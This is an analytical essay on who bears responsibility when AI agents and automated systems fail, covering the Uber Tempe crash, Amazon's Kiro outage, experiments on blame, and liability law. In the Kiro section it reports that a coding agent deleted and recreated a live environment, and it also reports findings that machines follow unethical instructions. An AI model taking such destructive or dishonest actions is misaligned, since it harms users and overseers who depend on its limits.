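The clerk had the authority to refuse the request but lacked the information to decide, and she couldn't get it in 48 seconds. Arguably, she should have made the call anyway and let the queue grow, since requests wait until they are answered. If the finance manager accepts a backlog, she had a real choice and should explain why she didn't call. If he instead rates reviewers by how many cases they close, she was allowed to call but couldn't realistically do so.

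She is still responsible for errors she could have caught in 48 seconds, such as a payment of 900 euros for an invoice of 90. After a few days at this pace, she could also have told the finance manager that she no longer had time to call suppliers. Once she has told him, she has done about all her role allows.

The finance manager has more to explain than the clerk who gave the approval. He tightened the threshold, and he could have found out how many cases that would add and calculated that 960 minutes for 1,200 cases leaves 48 seconds each. If he asked for a third reviewer and the executive refused, she is responsible for that refusal. The analyst is responsible for her figure if she used a catch rate from slower days without saying so. The engineer may have nothing to explain, unless he built a screen that hid the supplier's old account number. But an investigator who starts from the log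 will find only the clerk's name beside the approval.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system, even if that person had little control over what the system did. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the command to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Much of the blame fell on them.

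Blaming the nearest person is also convenient, because a firm can dismiss a clerk quickly, while hiring reviewers costs money and implies that a manager was wrong. But Elish's concept describes where blame tends to fall, and the person blamed may still have done something wrong.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

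| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system still doesn't brake hard, because its design rules out emergency braking that would only soften a crash |
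| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

The system never predicted Herzberg's path. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions. Its designers had also given it no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

Vasquez meets all three conditions of the test. She could brake at any time, nothing blocked her view, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment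 in pedestrian death* (2023).

The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Research cited in its report consistently finds that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Some lapses of attention are therefore predictable, but that does little to excuse starting to watch a television show.

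Other people at Uber had made decisions that Vasquez couldn't change:

- About five months before the crash, the company began to put one operator in each car instead of two.
- It switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's.
- It had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had those duties as well as his own, although he lacked experience in safety management.
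- It filmed its operators but rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos.

The people behind these decisions seem to meet the test more easily than she does. They had months rather than seconds to act. They knew from a few irregular checks that operators used their phones. Their cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

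The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the collision and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. People still read blame into the findings, but disagreed about who deserved it. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the agency's chair, who called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by the organization. The website Visual Expert objects that the probable cause identifies the driver and leaves out the contributing factors. Separating "probable" from "contributing" does seem to give more weight to whatever happened last. But both Vasquez's inattention and several of Uber's decisions may count as causes.

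Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they first passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She returned the case and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

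NHPR reports that Vasquez's lawyer told the judge a crash was "not a question of if but when" with only one operator in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Both can be right. Vasquez had enough control to answer for what she did, so she isn't a pure example of Elish's crumple zone. But it was unfair that nobody else had to answer in court for decisions that made her lapse more likely and more deadly. Polk's letter doesn't show whether the evidence against the company was weak or whether Arizona's criminal law didn't fit what it had done.

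When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. Vasquez could not have made any of these changes herself, even if she had been more careful.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Companies can also shift attention to the nearest human by how they describe an error. In December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected a tool that customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

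Amazon responded with a public statement that blamed user error, not AI. According to Gizmodo, it also called the problem "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". A role (a set of access permissions) was misconfigured, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

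Both descriptions can be true, because an agent with overly broad permissions can do more on its own than anyone intended. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that employees claimed the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and that the engineers, unusually, didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, but that the engineer had more access than expected.

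"User error" covers at least three decisions: to give the role its permissions, to let an agent inherit an engineer's access, and to allow changes without a second approval. Amazon didn't say in its statement whether one person made all three. The engineer is responsible for letting Kiro proceed if he knew how much it could delete. If his own access was wider than he realized, he may not have known this, and whoever set up or checked the role has more to answer for.

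Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. This doesn't prove that managers were at fault, since it isn't always careless to lack a safeguard that is added after an accident. But the engineer probably couldn't have imposed the rule on everyone, and an unnamed senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If that employee is right, somebody with more authority than the engineer had reason to act sooner.

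Amazon described a later incident similarly. In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could perhaps have checked the advice. Someone else was presumably in charge of the wiki, and someone decided that the tool could use it. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

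Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the Financial Times, an internal document for the meeting about these outages originally mentioned AI-assisted changes, but the mention was removed before the meeting. Amazon disputes much of the coverage, and there may have been a good reason for the edit. Still, if a record leaves out what the AI did, investigators will find it hard to trace responsibility beyond the engineer.

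### Who gets the blame in experiments

In four online experiments with 1,801 people, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people tended to blame the human rather than the machine, even when they were that human. Participants read about a two-member team that processes bank loans. One member was the participant or another person, and the other was an AI system or a human colleague. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but didn't show which member had caused it.

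Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores meant more responsibility for the first member, who was always human. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations (d).

| Experiment | People | Whose share | Partner is an AI | Partner is a colleague | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
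| 2, serious harm | 602 in both parts | An employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4, own view | 601 in both parts | The participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4, outside view | | Another person's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

In every case, people assigned the human a larger share of responsibility when the partner was an AI, whether the harm was falsified records or a filing error that made another team work some overtime. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see AI as less free to choose. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 percent of the effect. Neither how much of a mind people saw in the partner nor a feeling that AI threatened their own worth explained the effect.

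This could help explain how crumple zones form. People notice that the AI works within limits set by others, and hold its human partner responsible without asking what limits she worked under. It also means a clerk's sense of guilt is weak evidence that she did something wrong, since participants accepted a larger share of the responsibility for a mistake that nothing in the story traced to them.

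But participants could divide responsibility only between the AI and its human partner. They couldn't assign any to the bank, the manager who formed the team or the developer, so the experiments can't show whether people would protect those parties at the human partner's expense. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as correct, but if today's AI can't bear blame, people who give it less than half aren't necessarily wrong. They are wrong if they assign the AI's share to the nearest human when it belongs to somebody higher up. The scenarios were also imaginary and all set in one kind of workplace, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the studies.

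AI can also change what people ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, honesty fell to about 75 percent among those who gave it explicit rules, and to between 12 and 16 percent among those who only set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

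*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarizes wider findings that people ask for more dishonesty when they can give a machine general goals or training examples instead of spelling out each action. It also reports that machines are far more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions.

The warning from the die roll also applies to a finance department, although the two settings are very different. Suppose the finance manager tells the agents to "hold on to cash for as long as possible", and they start to pay small suppliers late. He never told them to break a contract, but he had the authority to write a clearer instruction, could easily have foreseen the result of this one, and had all the time he needed. He is as responsible for the late payments as if he had ordered them. He also removed people who might have refused when he replaced clerks with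 agents.

### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

Responsibility also affects how people behave before an accident. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The students sometimes missed events that the aid had missed, and sometimes followed its advice when better evidence contradicted it. They made fewer of these errors if they knew they would have to account for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance.

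In an earlier study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found no clear benefit from telling them that they would have to justify their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

If the effect is real, assigning responsibility changes q. At 48 seconds per case, the group's reviewers caught too few faulty cases for the tighter threshold to help. Holding them accountable for accuracy might raise their catch rate if they could do better by reading more closely, but it can't help with a forgery that takes a phone call to detect. If the finance manager holds reviewers accountable for the number of cases they close, they have a reason to read less. The evidence comes from flight simulations run more than 25 years ago,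 so the group should compare catch rates on planted errors before and after it changes what reviewers are accountable for.

Adding a second reviewer does not always solve the problem either. In another flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation had missed and to follow its wrong advice. This makes it less certain that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. But those crews were trying to do the task, and a colleague in the next seat might have objected to the operator watching a television show. The NTSB likewise suggests that a second operator reminds the driver of their duties.

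### Fixing responsibility in advance

An organization can settle many of these questions before anything goes wrong. The simplest way is to name a process owner for each workflow, as the group has done with its finance manager. Suppliers then know whom to ask, and employees know whom to warn. However, naming one person does little to clarify what everyone else is responsible for.

A responsibility matrix covers more people. The common version, known as RACI, states for each task who does the work (responsible), who answers for the result (accountable), whose advice is needed (consulted) and who must hear about it (informed). Normally only one person is accountable for each task. The group's matrix might include these lines:

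| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a threshold | Risk analyst | Finance manager | Reviewers | Executive |
| Give an agent new permissions | Engineer | Finance manager | Risk analyst | Reviewers |
| Approve a new bank account | Reviewer | Finance manager | The supplier, by phone | Engineer, if the agent missed a forgery |
| Set the number of reviewers | Finance manager | Executive | Reviewers | Risk analyst |

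The matrix would have shown the clerk and the finance manager that each was waiting for the other. Ahmed and colleagues describe how such confusion about authority in the division of labor can cause failures later. But a matrix can look complete and still be impossible to follow. The third line requires a phone call, and the table doesn't show that the reviewer has 48 seconds. The group should therefore also record, for each name, what that person may decide alone, which figures she sees and how much time she has. If nobody has the authority, information and time a task requires, the executive must change the job or accept responsibility for the gap herself.

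Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of what he or she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a regulator's rule in that area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally. It must show that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

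The "reasonable steps" duty is close to the test for individual roles. A manager can't excuse himself by saying he left the work to others, but a failure in his area isn't enough to make him guilty. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this supplier properly. He had not ensured that TSB obtained enough assurance of the supplier's readiness.

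An executive who relies on a developer's test results when deploying its AI agent is in a similar position. She can't repeat every test, but she can ask whether the developer tested invoices like hers and what would happen if its estimates were wrong. The regime wouldn't apply to the invoice group, which isn't a financial firm, but the group could adopt the same duty in its own contracts. Regulators have fined few managers under the regime, so it's hard to say how much the threat of a fine changes behavior.

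### Scapegoats and the power to suspend

Critics can object that naming one person only creates a crumple zone in advance, someone to take the blame. An executive could appoint an owner, cut his staff, ignore his warnings and dismiss him after the first large loss. Everyone else may also become less careful because the problem is now his responsibility. Uber's head of operations held its safety duties, which made the role something like a named owner, but the company still neglected those duties.

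The best reply is that the named person must have the power to suspend the system. If the finance manager can stop the agents without asking anyone, he can refuse to keep running a process that he can't make safe, and it becomes fair to ask why he let it continue. If he needs the executive's permission, the decision to continue is hers. He must also be able to use his power in practice. He needs to see the error figures in time, people must be available to do the agents' work, and he must not lose his bonus whenever payments run late. The group can check some of this by having him suspend one kind of payment for a day as a drill.

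A person's power must also cover what she is held responsible for. Vasquez could stop the car at any moment, but she couldn't stop Uber from testing with one operator and no emergency braking. Similarly, a reviewer who can refuse an invoice is answerable for that invoice but not for the threshold, the staffing or the pace. If the executive overrules the finance manager and restarts the agents, the log should record the executive's name and reasons, because the executive is then responsible for letting them run.

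## How the law assigns liability to deploying organizations

The executive's name is in the log, so the group knows whom to question. A supplier that wants compensation will normally sue the company, which has more money than the executive. Regulators can sometimes pursue managers personally, as under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, but most of the law on harm done by AI agents concerns companies.

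Some claims don't depend on who or what made the mistake. The firm that paid 3,000 euros to a forger still owes its supplier 3,000 euros under their contract, however careful it was. The supplier will find it harder to recover further losses, such as an order it turned down because it couldn't buy materials. People who have no contract with the firm also find it harder to recover their losses. In common-law countries such as the US, the UK and Canada, they usually have to rely on negligence, vicarious liability or product liability.

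### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the supplier must prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this lack of care caused a harm that courts compensate. A wrong payment alone doesn't prove negligence, because a careful firm can make one too.

Judge Learned Hand gave a rough test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. An owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the precaution is to ask the clerk. It costs c and lowers the expected loss by (q − p)L, so the firm is negligent if it lets the agent act alone when

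c < (q − p)L.

This is equivalent to p < q − c/L, the same condition under which the cost rule assigns a case to the clerk. However, a court would include the supplier's losses in L, while the firm may have counted only its own.

Courts treat Hand's test as a guide and rarely put numbers into it, but an organization that measures its own errors gives them numbers to use. In the earlier example of the overloaded reviewers, a tighter threshold raised the number of errors that got through from 9 a day to about 14. The finance manager could have restored the old threshold at no cost. If he knew the figures and did nothing, a court could easily find the firm negligent.

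Most of the evidence the supplier needs is in the firm's own logs. The supplier may also be unable to recover its loss in negligence, because common-law courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. Exceptions include losses caused by careless statements that somebody reasonably relied on.

### Vicarious liability

If a clerk carelessly pays the wrong account as part of her job, her employer is liable for her negligence even if it trained and supervised her well. This is called vicarious liability, and it requires a wrong by a person who works for the employer. An AI agent is not an employee, and the law does not treat it as capable of committing a wrong.

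Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. A firm therefore can't escape liability by claiming that its software acted on its own.

When a clerk's mistake harms a supplier, the supplier has to prove only that the clerk was careless. If the firm replaces the clerk with an AI agent, the supplier has to prove that somebody who built, configured or supervised the agent was careless, so the same mistake becomes harder to sue over. Lawmakers could remove this difference by treating an agent's acts as an employee's, but courts would then need a standard of careful behavior for machines. If they compared the agent with a careful clerk, paying an invoice dated 31 February would count as careless, but trusting a forged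 data field probably would not. The firm could then be liable for the few mistakes that no clerk would make, even if its agent made far fewer mistakes overall than any clerk.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that a vendor of AI hiring software can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. The word "agent" causes some confusion here because the alleged agent is Workday, the company, not its software.

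### Product liability

Product liability is often strict, meaning the claimant must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. It applies mainly to companies that make or sell a product. The deploying firm is usually just a customer, so any such claim by the supplier would be against the developer.

One wrong payment doesn't prove that an AI agent is defective. If the developer sold the agent as 99 percent accurate and it is, the firm bought an agent that was expected to make some errors. An update that makes the agent skip its check for changed bank accounts would be much stronger evidence of a defect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, according to Dickinson Wright, but the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective.

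### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's automated system concerned a chatbot's advice about an airfare and involved a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the lower fare after traveling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline gave no reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied on 17 November. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

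British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a case of negligent misrepresentation (Rivers, 2024). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, since employers are normally liable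 for what their staff tell customers at work.

Rivers also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the right information was elsewhere on its site, but didn't explain why a customer should trust one page over another or check them against each other. It also relied on contract terms that it never produced.

He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees, a total of 812.02. Based on the fares itemized in the ruling, the damages should have been 670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt 20 dollars.

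### How far the ruling reaches

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent, and courts in British Columbia and elsewhere don't have to follow it. It isn't a court decision (Business Law Today), and the tribunal that made it hears small claims of up to 5,000 dollars (Lerners, *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*). Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

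The ruling also doesn't establish how accurate a chatbot has to be. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no precautions to assess. If the airline had proved that the chatbot answered 999 questions in 1,000 correctly and that staff checked a sample every week, a court might have called that reasonable care. A customer who received the one wrong answer would then have lost, despite being just as badly misled.

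Two weeks later, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result about a business information service. Its software had matched a notice to the wrong company and published a statement that the company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The service argued that the process was automatic and no person had acted, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to use the software. Still, few rulings concern AI agents themselves. In *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), Baker McKenzie finds few US decisions that mention them explicitly, but expects existing principles to require companies to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do.

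### Requests to take over under UK law

Ordinary negligence law has no fixed rule for when responsibility passes to the person who receives a case that an AI agent escalates. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains such a rule for cars.

The Act distinguishes several parties. The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but isn't driving. The authorised self-driving entity is the company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself. A licensed operator, such as a robotaxi service, runs journeys with no user-in-charge.

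| Situation | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| A person drives | That person, as an ordinary driver |
| The car drives itself with a user-in-charge | The authorised self-driving entity |
| The car has asked her to take over, and she still has time | The entity, until she takes control |
| The time has run out | The user-in-charge, even if she hasn't taken control |
| The car drives itself with no user-in-charge | The entity for the driving itself, and the licensed operator for overseeing the journey |

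Before the government authorizes a car, it has to be satisfied that the car's requests for the user to take over meet certain conditions. The user has to be able to perceive the request and must have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

The table covers driving offenses and regulatory duties, not compensation. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offenses such as speeding while the car drives itself. The regulator can fine the entity or suspend its authorization. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait for the companies to settle who that was. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

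In the invoice group, the same idea would move responsibility to the clerk only if an escalation reached her with enough information and time. A queue that gives her 48 seconds for a case that needs a phone call would fail this test. The Act wouldn't have helped Vasquez in Tempe. She would still have been the driver, because a vehicle doesn't count as traveling autonomously if someone has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately.

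### The EU's rules on oversight and products

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and watch for automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. The Act gives no formula for this, but it sets one threshold. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must check a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and migration.

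Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deploying organizations to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. An organization would be in breach if its reviewer can't refuse a case or has no time to understand it, even if the reviewer's name is on every approval.

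These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that sorts the group's job applicants would be.

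Breaking these rules can lead to fines, but the Act gives victims no general right to damages. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal to make AI negligence claims easier, so national law still governs such claims.

The new Product Liability Directive gives victims a claim, mostly against manufacturers. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software, including AI, counts as a product. The claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

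But the directive wouldn't help the unpaid supplier. It protects natural persons, not companies, and covers injury, damage to non-professional property and loss of non-professional data, but not purely financial loss. An organization that deploys AI isn't liable under the directive merely for using a defective product, but it becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control.

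### US law already in force

California's AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026. PYMNTS reports that the law bars defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from defending themselves by blaming the AI for the harm. That defense is roughly the legal version of Matthias's argument about learning machines. The law leaves other defenses in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. If the supplier sued in California, the group couldn't answer that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that no careful firm would have foreseen a forged data field.

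So AB 316 removes an excuse without creating strict liability. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper arguing more generally that autonomy alone shouldn't create a responsibility gap in civil liability. Dickinson Wright reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit suing OpenAI over its agents' hacking, similarly contends that the company can't avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". The case relies on California's computer fraud law. Laws of this kind generally require knowing or intentional conduct, which is difficult to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

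Since 2000, federal law has recognized "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step, and a contract isn't invalid just because one helped to form it. If an agent orders 10,000 boxes of paper instead of 100, the organization that deployed it may have to pay. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) examines whether such a deal binds the user if the agent exceeded its authority. That uncertainty is a good reason to enforce the limits of the agent's authority through the purchasing software.

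Under state law on electronic transactions, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system may be able to cancel the deal if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size, and warns that companies can't avoid this rule with a contract that makes consumers solely liable.

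### Two bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Section 101 would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would also be strictly liable for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if they had taken all possible care.

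Deploying organizations would get more protection:

| The organization's position | Result under the bill |
|---|---|
| It used the product as the developer intended, and the developer is in the case and can pay | The court must dismiss it from the case if it asks |
| It substantially modified the product, or its intentional misuse caused the harm | It is liable as if it were the developer |
| The developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach | It may be liable in the developer's place, and can seek repayment |
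| Both contributed to the harm under sections 101 and 102 | Each may be liable for the portion it caused |

These rules would give the group little reason to set its threshold carefully. Suppose the developer lets customers choose any threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, and the finance manager carelessly picks 0.5. This would not be a substantial modification, because a modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it, and the developer offered this setting. It would not be misuse either, because the group used the product in a way the developer intended. The group could therefore ask the court to dismiss it from the case, and the supplier would have to prove that the developer was wrong to offer such a low setting.

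State law might fill this gap, because the bill displaces only conflicting state law and lets states give stronger protection. The developer could also instruct users not to use a setting below 0.95 for payments. The group might then be liable for misuse if it knowingly ignored that instruction.

The bill covers financial and reputational injury, so it reaches further than the EU's directive. It gives individuals and attorneys general the right to sue, but its definition of "person" lists companies separately from individuals. A supplier that is a company might not be able to sue on its own, even though the section titles refer to harm to a "business or consumer". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the approach would set back American AI and the economy.

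Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

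In that summary, the agent is reckless, which is odd because recklessness normally means that a person ignored a risk she knew about. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley had earlier described liability for users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". Under his version, a court would examine the organization's own decisions, such as its threshold and the permissions it gave the agent. The bill wouldn't cover an ordinary wrong payment under either version, but it might cover an invoice agent that broke into a supplier's computer to find a missing delivery record.

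Neither bill is law. In mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the AI Agent Accountability Act as a proposal. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports another House draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

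### Contracts that put the risk on the customer

Developers already use contracts to divide the risk with their business customers. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's business terms makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's commercial terms for Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, contain the same clause.

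These clauses leave the choice of threshold to the customer, which is sensible insofar as the customer knows its own stakes and reviewers. But the customer also needs a good estimate of p, and the developer may have the best evidence for it. None of the quoted clauses requires the developer to provide that evidence.

Terms for agents seem to be moving in the same direction. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to contracts, reports that OpenAI's terms of 30 September 2026 require people who deploy its "Dots" agents to set limits on the agents and monitor them, and make the deployers liable for the agents' transactions. Many other contracts barely address the issue. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* reviewed several agent platforms' terms and found mostly standard disclaimers. Developers accept some risks. Under its *Service Terms*, for example, OpenAI promises to cover business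 customers against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property, but this promise doesn't cover a wrong payment.

A developer can also require human involvement by contract. Anthropic's new usage policy, which takes effect on 12 November 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the human overseer must have the authority to review and change the AI's recommendations. The customer therefore can't lower the threshold so far that the agent makes these decisions alone, however accurate it becomes.

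These terms do not bind the supplier, who never agreed to them. PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The supplier can still pursue the group, and the contract mainly affects whether the group can recover its money from the developer. Section 201 of the U.S. Senate bill would restrict even that use by making a term unenforceable if it waives rights or unreasonably limits the developer's liability to a deploying organization.

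### Strict liability, negligence and the threshold

Suppose the group gives an agent the new job of suspending suppliers that look fraudulent. A wrong decision costs the group 50 euros in paperwork and an honest supplier 950 euros in lost business. Asking the clerk costs 20 euros, and q is 0.98. The table shows the lowest p at which the group would save money by letting the agent act alone. It assumes that the clerk's errors are honest and don't count as negligence.

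| Liability rule | Cost to the group of an agent's error | Cost to the group of a clerk's error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €50 | €50 | 0.58 |
| Negligence, with a court that applies Hand's test accurately | €50 if p is at least 0.96, otherwise €1,000 | €50 | 0.96 |
| Strict liability for all errors | €1,000 | €1,000 | 0.96 |
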